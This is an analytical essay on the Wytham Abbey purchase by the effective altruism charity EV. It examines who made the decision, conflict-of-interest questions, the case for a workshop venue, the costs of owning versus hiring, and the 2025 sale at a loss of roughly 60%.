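# The Defenses of the Wytham Abbey Purchase

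## The purchase and who was responsible for it

In April 2022 a British charity bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house just outside Oxford, for slightly under £15 million to use as a venue for workshops. The charity was part of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Much of the interest in the venue came from longtermists, who hold that protecting the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks and worry especially about human extinction.

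People in this movement compare charities by how much good each pound does, so a country house was awkward for them to own. When the purchase became widely known in December 2022, critics inside and outside the movement objected, and the two people closest to the decision defended it in public. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, had proposed the project and raised the money. Claire Zabel had assessed the grant at Open Philanthropy, which supplied most of the funds and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

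The house dates from 1480 and has a Grade I listing, the highest level of protection for a historic building in England. The estate agent later advertised it on Zoopla as having 27 bedrooms, eight reception rooms, about 27,000 square feet of floor space and about 23 acres of grounds. Some critics thought the charity had bought the whole 2,500-acre estate around it. Shakeel Hashim, who handled communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that the purchase included less than 1% of that land.

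### From the grant to the public row

Open Philanthropy committed the funding in November 2021, and the charity completed the purchase the following April. Most outsiders could first have learned of it from a line in an August 2022 *New Yorker* profile of the philosopher William MacAskill. Hardly anyone reacted to the line, which described the house as "a palatial estate near Oxford" and placed the purchase in the previous year. That fits the commitment date better than the completion date.

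In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and people began looking closely at where EA money had gone. In early December Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the movement, tweeted about the house. Jeroen Willems, an EA Forum user who disliked much of Torres's writing but thought this point was fair, then asked on the forum why the Centre for Effective Altruism had bought the house. He later added a note saying he had written quickly and judged prematurely. Cotton-Barratt answered at length. Zabel then gave the funder's side and named the donor, which Cotton-Barratt had not done.

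The charity put the house up for sale in 2024 and sold it in 2025 for £5.95 million, according to the charity's accounts, cited in Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m*. The charity said it was selling because the project "did not meet the funding bar of our major funders". A funding bar is the minimum good per dollar that a funder requires to make a grant. It rises when money is scarce and falls when money is plentiful, as it was in November 2021.

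Good Ventures is the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Its grant page, *Effective Ventures Foundation*, lists two grants totalling £17,324,697 (about $23.2 million at the time), awarded in December 2021. Open Philanthropy had earlier put the total at £17,300,000. The grants exceeded the price of the house by more than £2.3 million because they also covered renovation and operation. Cotton-Barratt and his wife also committed to covering a small part of the costs, which Zabel described as a signal of "skin in the game". None of the money came from FTX or people connected with it. Hashim had said so before Willems asked his question, and Cotton-Barratt repeated it.

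### "Not a CEA decision"

Cotton-Barratt began his defense by addressing whose decision the purchase had been. Willems and nearly everyone else had blamed the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which Cotton-Barratt thought was misleading because the name had referred to two different things.

Two organizations were known as CEA. One was a legal entity, a charity that houses many projects, and it bought the house. It had taken the name as a background label when it existed to hold 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income. The other was a project inside that charity. It runs the EA Forum and the EA Global conferences, and it had made the name famous. The charity now calls itself Effective Ventures, or EV, and Cotton-Barratt said it had changed its name to end this sort of confusion. He also said that nobody on the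 staff of the project, which is what people usually mean by CEA, took part in the decision.

Readers had some excuse for the mix-up, and Cotton-Barratt accepted that the organisations were at fault. The buyer was still called the Centre for Effective Altruism at the time of the purchase. Jeff Kaufman, a forum user, checked the websites and found that EV announced its new name in September 2022, that CEA's site did not update its footer until late October, and that its staff page still used the old name for the umbrella charity on 30 November, days before the row began. Will Bradshaw, another user, pointed out that CEA has no legal existence apart from EV, so anyone who gives to CEA gives to the charity that bought the house, with a restriction on how it may use the gift. A forum post called *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* objected to the arrangement itself, because one board could influence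 CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and several other bodies that outsiders took to be independent.

So the disambiguation does one useful job, which is to clear the staff who run the forum and the conferences. It leaves EV's board where it was. For the board, Cotton-Barratt had a second argument, and this one rests on fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an existing charity receives money for a project and runs it within its own legal entity. (One commenter pointed out that UK law has no such category. The project is simply part of the charity.)

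He split EV's involvement into two steps. First, the board agreed to sponsor the project, which meant that he would direct the grant to EV, and EV would buy the property and employ the staff. Second, EV spent the money on the house. The second step was formally the decision to buy, but by then EV owed it to the donor to use the money as intended, and "it would have been wild to decide anything else". He acknowledged that the first step was a real choice, but a choice about whether to host a project. The board never had £15 million in hand to spend on malaria nets. If it had refused, he thought the project would probably have gone ahead through another vehicle.

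That last claim is plausible, because the funder was willing and the proposer was determined. But finding another buyer would have taken some work. A forum user called RobertJones noted that a benefactor who bought the house privately would have owed about £750,000 in stamp duty, from which a charity is exempt, so the obvious substitute was another charity with trustees prepared to own a manor house. EV's agreement therefore helped the project, even if EV was replaceable.

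Forum users disagreed about how much scrutiny a sponsor owes a project. Linch put the responsibility mainly on Cotton-Barratt and his funder, and little on EV. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, agreed that a sponsor should apply some minimal test of whether a project is worth supporting, but thought it should go no further, because small projects would worry constantly if their host could pull out whenever it disliked a decision. A user called lastmistborn replied that the question was whether EV should take on this project, with its enormous initial cost and its running costs, and that nobody was asking EV to overrule a project it already hosted.

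Lastmistborn's argument seems stronger to me, at least for a project of this size. Nanda's worry applies to a three-person research group that needs someone to run its payroll. A sponsor that takes ownership of a Grade I listed house is also responsible for its upkeep and publicly associated with it for as long as it owns the house.

### The freedom to sell

A stronger objection to the earmarking argument drew on another part of Cotton-Barratt's reply. He had argued that the experiment was cheaper than it looked because "we retain the underlying asset of the building". One commenter noticed that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that EV had no choice. If the grant bound EV to use the house only as a conference centre, EV could not sell it to recover the money, so the resale value did not make the experiment cheaper. If EV was free to sell, then every month it kept the house it was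 deciding that a venue was a better use of the money than anything else the sale could fund.

The terms of the grant mostly settle which of these was true. Good Ventures records that Open Philanthropy and EV would examine the venue's impact together and that, if it proved less cost-effective than the alternatives, the proceeds of a sale would support EV's ongoing operations. Zabel described the same understanding. The earmark therefore governed the purchase but did not permanently fix how the house would be used. It explains why EV bought the house in April 2022, but does much less to explain why EV still owned it in December.

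One reply is that the choice to keep the abbey belonged to Open Philanthropy, EV's main funder, at least as much as to EV. Zabel wrote that sale proceeds would replace some of the future grants that EV would otherwise receive from Open Philanthropy and others, so a sale would have left EV about as rich as before and Open Philanthropy richer. RobertJones doubted that this offset was so reliable, because EV might spend the proceeds on something Open Philanthropy would never have funded, or Open Philanthropy might stop funding EV altogether, leaving no future grants to reduce.

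Even on the friendlier reading, this shows only that two organisations were choosing to keep the house. They may have had good reason to, since a quick sale eight months in would have wasted the costs of buying and lost any chance of learning whether the venue worked. But that defends the venue on its merits, and the appeal to earmarked money was meant to show that EV didn't need such a defense.

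It also matters that the donor was Open Philanthropy, whose whole business is choosing between uses of money like this one. While the donor was anonymous, readers could imagine a rich individual who wanted a conference centre and would otherwise have kept the money. One commenter said that would be basically fine, but that funding from another EA group would be less so. David Manheim, who thought the purchase a reasonable investment and disliked most of the criticism, conceded that the news of Open Philanthropy's role made criticism "far more reasonable".

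According to Zabel, Open Philanthropy had more money in late 2021 than it could easily place and few people to assess grants. It was experimenting with saying yes by default to projects that were ready to start, and with giving experienced people outside its staff some influence over spending. Its staff debated the amount and structure of this grant, and Zabel told Cotton-Barratt of their doubts, including whether the process was moving too fast and whether he had underestimated the cost of refurbishment and upkeep, but they went ahead. So EV defended the purchase by saying it had acted on the donor's wishes, while the donor had been experimenting with relying on the judgment of people like Cotton-Barratt, who also sat on EV's board.

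### Zabel's two roles

Zabel had also been a trustee on that board since July 2019. She was the grant investigator, the person at Open Philanthropy who examines a proposal and makes the case for or against it. She disclosed both roles in her first reply on the forum. Jack Lewars, who worked at the charity One for the World, asked whether anyone had treated this as a conflict of interest.

She answered that large funders commonly serve on the boards of organisations they support. She had joined EV's board partly because Open Philanthropy expected advantages from combining the roles, including having her investigate grants to EV. The leaders of both organisations knew about this arrangement, and EV did not pay her.

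Lewars was not satisfied. In twelve years of charity work he had submitted at least 200 funding bids and won money from at least 50 grantmakers, and he had never seen this arrangement. He could accept a funder taking a seat on a charity's board, but he was astonished that the same person would then assess that charity's application for more than £10 million when Open Philanthropy could have given it to somebody else. He assumed that everyone had acted in good faith, but he worried that people with divided loyalties make worse decisions without noticing, and that outsiders would suspect bias.

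The user Larks compared the situation to start-ups, where an investor who owned more than half of a company would look negligent without a board seat. On this view, Zabel was on EV's board to look after Open Philanthropy's interests, so her two roles hardly conflicted. A user called Jason gave the most careful defense. He thought there was a mild conflict that Open Philanthropy was entitled to waive. He argued that Zabel had nothing to gain personally, that the money did not come from small donors, whose consent would have been impractical to seek, and that handing the decision to a colleague would have wasted the inside knowledge she was put on the board to gain. He attached the conditions that the ultimate donor should have known about her dual role before approving so large a sum, and that somebody should have disclosed it publicly at the outset, which would have taken almost no effort.

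Jason's argument works for Open Philanthropy, which may take whatever risks it likes with its own donor's money, but it works less well for EV. Trustees owe their duty to the charity, and EV had its own interests in the deal because it would own the building and be responsible for it. Yet one member of EV's board had proposed the project, and another had investigated the grant that paid for it. Neither said in those replies whether they had recused themselves from the board's vote. If they had, the rest of the board made an independent decision to sponsor the project; otherwise, Cotton-Barratt's description of EV as agreeing to host somebody else's project is hard to sustain.

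Lewars also saw the grant as part of a wider habit, and he had some grounds for this view. The *EA Funds organisational update* describes a similar overlap at EA Funds, another EV project. The chairs of two of its grantmaking funds had kept those posts after taking jobs at Open Philanthropy, where Zabel supervised them.

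## The case for a dedicated workshop venue near Oxford

Cotton-Barratt wanted a venue because of workshops he had attended. As a PhD student he went to Oberwolfach, a mathematics research centre funded by the German government, and thought its workshops were the best of his doctorate. Later he attended an "extremely productive" workshop at the Brocher Foundation in Switzerland on ethical issues in measuring the global burden of disease. After talking to other researchers, some in other fields, he thought his experience was fairly normal.

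### The Oberwolfach model

He valued the immersion at these places. People spent their time exploring new ideas, and less of it showing off finished results, which he thought was very good for intellectual progress. Any group could in theory do the same in a hired hotel, but researchers would rather think about their subject than find and book one, arrange the food and deal with whatever goes wrong. So some workshops that people would gladly attend never take place. A permanent venue with its own staff does this work, leaving the experts to decide only what to discuss and whom to invite.

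He wanted this for a particular cluster of ideas, centered on the question of what is most important to do in the world. More people were asking that question and taking the reasoning seriously wherever it led. He saw effective altruism and averting existential risk as tentative answers, and thought open-minded inquiry would go better if events focused on the question itself.

He wanted the venue to make possible workshops that would not otherwise have taken place. He had also estimated that owning a venue would cost about as much as hiring one, but he wrote that "the main case for the project was not a cost-saving one". The purchase therefore has to be judged mainly on the number and quality of the extra workshops it produced.

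Similar venues already existed. Hashim named Oberwolfach, Brocher and the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center as inspirations, and Open Philanthropy mentioned Rockefeller and Brocher on its grant page. A forum user added the Max Planck Society's Ringberg Castle, in the Bavarian Alps. *Addicted to Flavour* (2026), a physicist's memoir, describes the workshops he organised there between 1988 and 2009 for groups of up to 35. The first two led to published proceedings. He values the last three (2003, 2006 and 2009), which had no published proceedings, for the discussion among a small, focused group.

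Much of what a good workshop produces is conversation, which may or may not turn up in somebody's paper years later. The workshop model is plausible for that reason, but it is very hard to audit because nearly all the evidence for it is testimony from people who enjoyed the workshops.

The analogy is also imperfect because mathematics and physics are old disciplines with plenty of people who can lead a strong workshop, while Cotton-Barratt's field was young and small. If the field was short of such people, a house would add less than it does in mathematics. In his reply, he did not estimate how many extra workshops he expected. One forum user complained that he could have written almost the same defense of a house costing £1.5 million or £150 million.

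### Zabel's argument about careers

Zabel supported the venue for a different reason. Her programme at Open Philanthropy evaluates grants mainly by how far, per dollar spent, they will lead promising people to build careers in areas longtermists care about. Her team had surveyed about 200 people who worked on longtermist causes or were interested in them. Many said in-person events had strongly influenced them, particularly events where newcomers met experienced people who worked in the area full time. Some other data and the team's general experience also suggested that such events were influential.

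This is decent evidence that events matter to people who end up in or near the field. It can't give a success rate, though, because people who got little from a retreat and went into unrelated work are unlikely to be among the 200. Respondents also can't know what they would have done otherwise, and people keen enough to give up a weekend for a workshop may already have been close to changing career. Many of the events they remembered presumably took place in hired rooms, so the survey supports running more events but doesn't show whether anyone should buy a house to hold them.

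Zabel based her case for the house itself on practical experience. The number of events was growing fast, she said, and suitable venues were scarce and booked far in advance, which made spontaneous events difficult. Some venues had faults that organisers discovered only once the event had begun. She had seen events go substantially worse as a result, and had seen organisers move everybody to another venue halfway through. Each new venue also took staff time, because somebody had to learn the layout, find local suppliers and move equipment in and out. Open Philanthropy valued that time highly, since few people in the movement were good at this work. Another forum user agreed, and thought critics often asked organisers to do extremely time-consuming things with little idea of how hard it is to run an event at all.

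These complaints are ordinary and believable, and they make a good case for having a dependable venue, but a weaker one for any particular house. The projects Open Philanthropy supported ran dozens of events a year, disproportionately in the San Francisco Bay Area and the UK, and a house near Oxford could help only with those in the UK.

Cotton-Barratt and Zabel also wanted the building for somewhat different purposes, which mattered later. Cotton-Barratt hoped for open-ended inquiry, while Open Philanthropy planned to review the project using its usual measures of community growth. A week in which ten established researchers changed each other's minds might have been exactly what he wanted but scored poorly on a measure of new careers. One doubt Zabel's team had at the time was whether anyone had worked out clearly enough how many events there would be, what kinds they would be, how valuable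 they would be, and whether this house would suit enough of them.

### Choosing the house

Cotton-Barratt's group looked at many properties online and visited the three it found that were for sale, had at least 20 bedrooms, and were within about 50 minutes of Oxford. All three were country houses, which people in England commonly turn into event venues.

| | Cheapest house | Middle house | Wytham Abbey |
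|---|---|---|---|
| Price | about £6M | about £9M | just under £15M |
| Floor area | roughly 20,000 sq ft | roughly 20,000 sq ft | about 27,000 sq ft |
| Price per square foot | about £300 | about £450 | about £550 |
| Large common rooms | one, for perhaps 40 people at most | one, for perhaps 40 people at most | several, for more than 40 people |
| Work needed before use | millions of pounds, probably years | millions of pounds, probably years | significantly less |

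Each of the cheaper houses had only one large room, which guests would have needed for both meals and workshop sessions. An extension might have solved this, but planning permission was uncertain. Cotton-Barratt also noted that owners may not recover renovation costs when they sell, because the next buyer may want different things from the house. Wytham was also easier to reach than the cheaper houses.

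Wytham cost nearly £6 million more than the middle house. Repairs to the middle house "running into the millions" could have closed much of that gap, though we can't tell how much without an estimate, and the years they might have taken probably mattered as much as the money. Wytham was not quite ready either. Effective Ventures Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* says the project had to repair the electrical, heating, fire safety and drainage systems and apply for permission to change the building's use. The project also hoped that conservation grants would help pay for roof repairs. But it held about 30 workshops and conferences that year, so Cotton-Barratt was broadly right that people could use the house straight away.

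He may have been wrong to expect a shortage of common space rather than bedrooms. He chose Wytham partly for common rooms that held more than 40 people, but it has 27 bedrooms, so many guests at a residential workshop of that size would have had to share or sleep elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's review later found that the number of bedrooms and bathrooms limited the events and audiences the house suited.

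Three visits seem few for a purchase of this size, but these were the only houses for sale the group had found that met its criteria. Visiting more would have meant relaxing the criteria or waiting. Zabel's team had wondered whether to wait in case a better opportunity came up in the next few years, and Cotton-Barratt doesn't really answer this in his reply. Organisers could have kept hiring venues, with the trouble Zabel described, while he found out how many people wanted to run workshops.

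He said the group had not bought somewhere cheaper because it wanted easy access to the intellectual communities in Oxford, and prices did not fall much with distance until the journey from Oxford and London became significantly longer. Zabel added that it is hard to attract busy professionals to remote venues, which also take up more of everybody's time. These points address the suggestion of buying a similar house a little further out, but they are less convincing against buying a different kind of building in a much cheaper town. One forum user later pointed to CEEALAR, a residential centre in Blackpool, as far cheaper to run.

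The Oberwolfach model only partly supports a site near Oxford. Oberwolfach is in a small village in the Black Forest, and mathematicians travel there from around the world because the workshops are good. If these places work because of immersion, guests who stay for several days have little need of a nearby university. A location near Oxford is most useful for people who can spare only an afternoon or who already live in the city.

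### The argument from beautiful settings

Some supporters went further than Cotton-Barratt. One academic, who had been to about 70 conferences, wrote that beautiful, old and unusual venues make people take ideas more seriously and think more creatively, and that they help attract talented people. He suspected that meeting in a building from 1480 might encourage people to think in terms of centuries. He admitted that the effect was hard to quantify but believed it was real.

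Another user replied that a benefit nobody can quantify is a very convenient reason to spend money on fancy venues. That user accepted that guests need decent bedrooms and shouldn't have to cook, but doubted that anything above this was worth paying for. The user also argued that places like Ringberg didn't help the case, because institutions that make no promise to spend money effectively may buy beautiful venues simply because their members like them. A third user said that charities that feel good but achieve little defend themselves in the same way.

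The suspicion is reasonable, because the people best placed to report that a lovely house improves their thinking are the people who get to stay in it. Their reports may still be true, but they needed checking against other evidence, such as what similar groups achieved in plainer surroundings, and nobody in the discussion offered that comparison. The suspicion applies less to Cotton-Barratt than to his supporters, since his stated reasons for choosing Wytham were its rooms, size, access and condition.

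### What took place there

In its first full year, the project hired a project manager, a house manager, a chef and a member of staff to run events, and it held about 30 events. It aimed for about 40 the next year but held about 20, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (EV)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024*. EV decided in March 2024 to wind the project down, and its funding ran out at the end of April, ten months into that second year. The project still averaged fewer events a month over those ten months, about 2 compared with about 2.5 the year before.

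Outsiders could learn little about what these events were. In a forum discussion of a Bloomberg article, *Inside Wytham Abbey, the £15 Million Castle Effective Altruism Must Sell [Bloomberg]*, a critic noted that the abbey's website listed only eleven workshops. Others replied that many events probably went unlisted and that some listed events were held repeatedly. One user, for example, believed that the Future Impact Group met there every term. The totals in the charity's accounts support the claim that many events went unlisted.

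The best-described event is a private research retreat in 2023. A group called ACS brought together people who work on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, and people who study active inference, a theory from neuroscience about how living things perceive and act. A forum user who had helped to organise events at the abbey wrote that the retreat attracted some of the best people from both fields and was valuable for the alignment research he cared about. He also said that being near Oxford had been very useful. He disclosed several connections, including friends on the Wytham project and Open Philanthropy funding for the organisation he led. Still, the retreat comes close to what Cotton-Barratt had described, with two research communities meeting to explore what they had in common.

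Running the house was expensive. Effective Ventures Foundation charged £964,251 to the Wytham Abbey operating fund in the year to June 2024, or roughly £48,000 for each of the 20 events, excluding £151,062 charged to a separate fund that held the building. Two other projects inside the charity, GovAI (which researches AI governance) and Longview (which advises philanthropists), put a combined £13,500 towards running the house that year.

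### Open Philanthropy's 2024 review

The person who led Open Philanthropy's 2024 review set out three kinds of benefit. The first was the money saved by giving a free venue to events that would have taken place anyway. The second was events that would not otherwise have happened, which Cotton-Barratt had wanted. Some organisers could not have raised money for a venue in time, and others had no staff to find one and arrange the food. The evaluator thought the house probably also reminded people that they could run a retreat fairly easily.

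The third was better events. The seclusion, the closeness to nature, and the rooms' layout and decoration might have led to deeper conversations, and several people had told the evaluator that the house felt like a good place for an event. Without the venue, some groups would have met for less time or gone home each night, and some probably benefited from the Wytham team's experience.

The evaluator compared these benefits with the cost of running the house, leaving aside the money tied up in the building. Based on the record so far, the running costs clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy would pay for the benefits under its 2024 funding bar. Under the bar it used before November 2022, which applied when it made the grant, the benefits would have comfortably exceeded the running costs.

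The workshops were worth their running costs by the funder's own earlier standard, which partly supports the defence of the purchase. But the comparison covered operating costs, so it can't show that the benefits would also have justified buying a £15 million building. It also depended on how Open Philanthropy valued different kinds of event, and the organiser who praised the 2023 retreat guessed that he would disagree with some of those valuations. The evaluator's summary gave no figures that outsiders could check.

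The evaluator then considered whether the project would improve. This part of the decision was much closer, because there were reasons to expect lower costs and greater benefits, but the evaluator was not optimistic enough to recommend more funding. The abbey's track record, its physical limits and assumptions about the value of different events all mattered more than publicity did. The evaluator thought the team had run the project well overall.

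### Cotton-Barratt's reassessment

Open Philanthropy briefly consulted Cotton-Barratt as a courtesy before the decision, and he later explained how his views had changed. He had underestimated the cost of staff and maintenance, and he still wasn't sure whether a "shoestring" version of the project would have been possible. Money had become scarcer since FTX collapsed, so spending it to make more things happen was less attractive. The venue had also hosted "somewhat fewer really excellent events" than he had hoped, although he felt good about many of them and great about several.

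He thought some of the biggest benefits may have come from very valuable events that would not have happened without the house, but he conceded that this was hard to quantify and that people could reasonably differ about it. The main case for the purchase was therefore still unmeasured after two years of operation. The charity's accounts give the number of events, but neither he nor the evaluator published a count of how many would not have happened otherwise.

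He was not sure he agreed with closing the project. He thought it had been improving as the team sorted out its processes and got better at finding and supporting people to direct strong workshops. He also expected the communities it served to grow and supply more good events. His best guess was that continued funding might have looked unwise by 2026 but quite wise by the early 2030s.

That guess depends on the supply of excellent workshops growing, and the supply had already fallen short of his hopes once. Two years is a short trial for such an institution, though, and the abbey's drains were under repair for part of its first full year. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that he could easily be wrong, that Open Philanthropy could reasonably judge the project over a shorter period, and that the speed of AI development might make any forecast into the 2030s unreliable.

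## Owning compared with hiring, and the resale argument

Cotton-Barratt and Zabel both argued that the abbey was cheaper than it looked, but they measured different things. Cotton-Barratt compared owning the house with hiring venues for events that would have happened anyway. His group calculated that owning was somewhere between "moderately money-saving" and "mildly money-spending", depending on assumptions such as how much people used the house, for which the group had no good data. Zabel addressed the size of the grant. Because EV could resell the house, Open Philanthropy modelled the amount at stake as low millions of dollars instead of the full price. She wrote that her team wouldn't have been surprised to lose money, but that "losing most of the investment seemed unlikely".

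Forum users asked almost immediately to see the calculations. One wanted them shown alongside the cost of running conferences elsewhere, and pointed out that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes its own. Neither Cotton-Barratt nor Zabel gave totals in their replies, and the 2024 review didn't either. Anyone checking the claims has to work out the totals from prices mentioned in the debate and from EV's accounts.

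### Hiring an Oxford college

The most useful prices came from a forum user who had run events in Oxford. In 2020 one college charged at least £70 a night for a standard room, £45 a day for meals and about £1,000 a day for four lecture rooms, or about £4,500 a day for 30 people. The user estimated £6,000 a day for 40 people and more lecture rooms. The user put dollar signs on some of these figures, but the totals add up only if they are all in pounds.

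An owner pays no hire fee but gives up the rent the building could have earned. RobertJones noted that gross rents in Oxfordshire ran at 4% to 5% of a property's value, so a £15 million house ought to bring in at least £600,000 a year. He admitted the abbey would be hard to let as it stood, but thought £600,000 was roughly the least a commercial owner would expect from it, assuming EV had paid a fair price.

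Dividing £600,000 by the college's daily price gives a break-even point of 133 days a year for groups of 30, or 100 days for groups of 40. This understates the break-even point, because the college price includes meals, which would be an extra cost at Wytham. The house also needs upkeep when nobody visits. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* records a transfer of £279,816 from central funds for the abbey's annual running costs, in a year when it hosted no events. When the house is open, it also needs staff and food, which the £964,251 operating bill for 2023–24 presumably covered.

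| Costs of owning | Annual cost | Break-even days, 30 guests | Break-even days, 40 guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgone rent, against the full college price | £600,000 | 133 | 100 |
| Forgone rent, against the college price without meals | £600,000 | 190 | 143 |
| Forgone rent and empty-house upkeep, against the college price without meals | £880,000 | 279 | 210 |
| Forgone rent and 2023–24 running costs, against the full college price | £1,564,000 | 348 | 261 |

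The accounts give the number of events but not their length. If the average event lasted four days, 20 events would fill 80 days (22% of the year), the 30 events of the first full year would fill 120 (33%), and the 40 that the project was aiming for would fill 160 (44%). Eighty days at the college would have cost between £360,000 and £480,000, so owning cost more than three times as much as hiring in the second year. Even with 40 events, owning would have been cheaper than the college only for groups of 40, and only if upkeep and staff cost nothing extra.

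Some adjustments strengthen the case for buying the house. Organisers often need a hired venue for a day or two before an event and a day afterwards, which the same forum user thought could add 20% to 40% to the bill for a five-day event. That would raise the cost of 80 days at the college to somewhere between £430,000 and £670,000. The staff at Wytham also saved organisers time, so the last row of the table is too unfavourable to the house. Letting the house to outside groups on empty days could also have brought in some income.

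Ownership looks much better at Zabel's prices. She said venues often cost $30,000 to $100,000 per event, or about £22,000 to £75,000 at the exchange rate when Good Ventures made the grants. At £75,000 an event, the house would have broken even with 21 events a year, counting forgone rent and all its running costs. At £22,000, it would have needed about 70. But her range included events in the expensive San Francisco Bay Area, and five days at the college for 40 people would have cost only £30,000. Cotton-Barratt could have honestly reached "moderately money-saving" by assuming a busy house and expensive alternatives. At Oxford prices and with the use the house actually got, "mildly money-spending" understated the cost of owning it.

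Even this comparison assumes that every event would otherwise have been held at a hired venue, so it overstates the savings if some workshops happened only because the house was available.

### The Rose Garden Inn

Several people defended the purchase by pointing to the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel (now called Lighthaven) that Lightcone Infrastructure was buying. Lightcone provides gathering space for EA and related communities. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, gave the figures in the forum discussion. Lightcone had been paying about $1.5 million a year for 14,000 square feet of office space. It borrowed $20 million at 5% interest, $16.5 million for the inn and $3.5 million for renovation. Interest would come to $1 million a year and upkeep and utilities to about $500,000, so Lightcone expected to get 21,000 square feet indoors and another 15,000 outside for the same $1.5 million.

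This is a better argument for the inn than for the abbey. Lightcone already had a large rent bill, and the inn could serve as an office every day as well as host retreats, which its hotel zoning allowed. Lightcone had also been filling a smaller house in Berkeley about 75% of the time. The same rate at Wytham would have been 274 days a year, enough to pass every break-even figure in the table for groups of 40. But Wytham did not replace a comparable rent bill, and it depended on a supply of residential workshops that was smaller than its founders had hoped. Habryka thought the sums worked "less super obviously" for the abbey, though he still found it plausible that they did.

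The yearly interest on its loan also made Lightcone's cost of capital visible. EV had no mortgage, which made it easier to think of the £15 million as safely stored in the building.

### What the net cost left out

RobertJones objected to subtracting the resale value at all. Open Philanthropy would not own the house, so in his view it had to justify a £15 million grant, even if it hoped to give EV less in later years. Another user replied that Open Philanthropy could allow for the risk of falling out with EV. With a 10% chance of that, the expected cost would be 90% of the loss on resale plus 10% of £15 million, or £3.3 million if the house lost £2 million in value. The 10% was only an illustration, and a third user called it arbitrary, but the method is reasonable.

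RobertJones had a better objection. If the project succeeded, EV would keep the house indefinitely, and the whole £15 million would be gone, with maintenance on top. The resale value therefore made the purchase cheaper only if the venue failed. Some replies to a user who had asked why EV didn't sell in December 2022 stressed the costs of selling. The user responded that either EV could recover most of the money by selling, or it could not sell sensibly and the money was spent.

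The resale argument still holds for a trial of a few years, but the cost of the trial has to include the forgone rent. Four years at £600,000 a year is £2.4 million, or more than $3 million, even if the house loses no value. Zabel's figure of "low millions" would have been about right for a trial that ended with EV getting all its money back.

Other users thought £600,000 was too low, because £15 million in the stock market might return £1 million a year. One calculated that this would pay for five full-time researchers forever. The comparison somewhat overstates the cost of owning, because it doesn't subtract any rise in the house's value from the £1 million. Other users replied that a lack of money for salaries wasn't what held research back. This reply was stronger in November 2021, when money was plentiful and tying up £15 million seemed to cost Open Philanthropy little. A year later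 FTX had collapsed and other projects needed the money, which weakened the reply.

Putting so much money into one building was also risky. A supporter argued that property would diversify the movement's wealth, and noted in December 2022 that Oxford house prices had risen 8% that year while the holdings of the movement's donors in technology shares and cryptocurrency had fallen by more than half. That would be a good argument for owning a range of Oxford houses, but the price of a single 27-bedroom manor depends on the few buyers who happen to be looking. The manor's permitted use was also unusual. According to Savills, the agent that marketed the house, the council granted a change of use in July 2023 from apartments to a mixture of housing and a residential conference facility for EV. A buyer who wanted to run an ordinary hotel might well have had to apply for another change.

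In 2024, Open Philanthropy's evaluator reconsidered the capital held in the house, asking whether EV should sell even if another funder offered to cover the running costs. The evaluator looked at lost rent, past growth in property prices, returns on shares and how much financial risk was appropriate, and concluded that keeping the house would cost more than any realistic new funder could make up for.

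### The sale

EV put the abbey on the market in May 2024 at about the price it had paid. Its accounts at the end of June still listed freehold property worth £16.2 million. About £1.4 million of that was Lakeside, an accommodation building in Oxford, which leaves roughly £14.8 million for the abbey. The trustees signed those accounts in March 2025 without writing the value down.

Later in 2025, EV cut the guide price to £5.95 million on the advice of Savills and another property firm, Knight Frank. The cut led to an impairment of £8,593,798, which is a write-down made when an asset is worth less than its book value. EV completed the sale in November 2025. Its accounts list the sale price as £6 million, while Civil Society reported £5.95 million. EV had already deducted some depreciation from the book value, so the difference between the purchase and sale prices was larger than the impairment,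 at about £9 million, or 60% of the purchase price.

That gap was far larger than the cost of running the place. The abbey's designated fund spent £1,993,631 in the year to June 2023, a year of heavy repairs, according to Effective Ventures Foundation. Running the house cost roughly £3.1 million over the three years to June 2025, excluding depreciation, which would count the fall in value twice. With the £9 million loss, the project cost about £12 million for some 50 events, or £240,000 each, not counting what the money could have earned. Hiring venues for 50 events at the top of Zabel's range would have cost about £3.7 million. The resale price affected the total more than anything the staff did. Had the abbey sold for £13 million, the project would have cost nearer £100,000 an event.

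### Why it sold for so little

Effective Ventures blamed the market, citing "significant reductions in market sentiment" since 2022. Forum users were not all convinced, and one pointed out that UK property prices overall hadn't dropped. The market for country houses had weakened by 2024, with sales taking longer and some owners offering discounts, but a fall of 60% needs more explanation. As a rough comparison, EV's other property, Lakeside, sold for £1.2 million, about a seventh less than its book value. One small building in the city is weak evidence about manor houses, but its price suggests that EV could sell property in those years without a very large loss.

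Overpayment can't easily explain the whole loss, though it's natural to suspect it because EV paid more per square foot than the price of either of the other houses Cotton-Barratt's group visited. The abbey sold for £6 million, or about £220 a square foot, while the cheaper of those two houses had been priced at about £300 and needed millions of pounds of work. If £300 was a fair price in 2021, the abbey was worth at least £8 million then. Either prices for houses of this kind had been too high, or the market, the building or the seller's position changed afterwards.

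One user wondered whether EV had found more repairs to do, which is possible in a house of that age. The same user suggested that EV might have recovered some money by selling parts of the property separately, but the accounts give little support for that. EV received £1,284,700 from selling fixed assets in the year before it sold the abbey, nearly all of it from Lakeside.

A third explanation is that EV sold in too much of a hurry. In spring 2024, Habryka warned that a house like this could take many years to sell at its market value, and that a quick sale would mean a huge loss. He had earlier guessed that the gap between the purchase and resale prices would be $1 million to $3 million. The guess is consistent with the warning if it assumed a patient seller, but then Open Philanthropy's low estimate of the cost depended on EV being able to wait. After the sale, another user blamed the haste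 on bad publicity, but added that the amount lost to haste was uncertain and might be zero. Someone else replied that the abbey had been for sale for 18 months, which suggests that EV did not rush, although for much of that time it asked for a price that nobody would pay.

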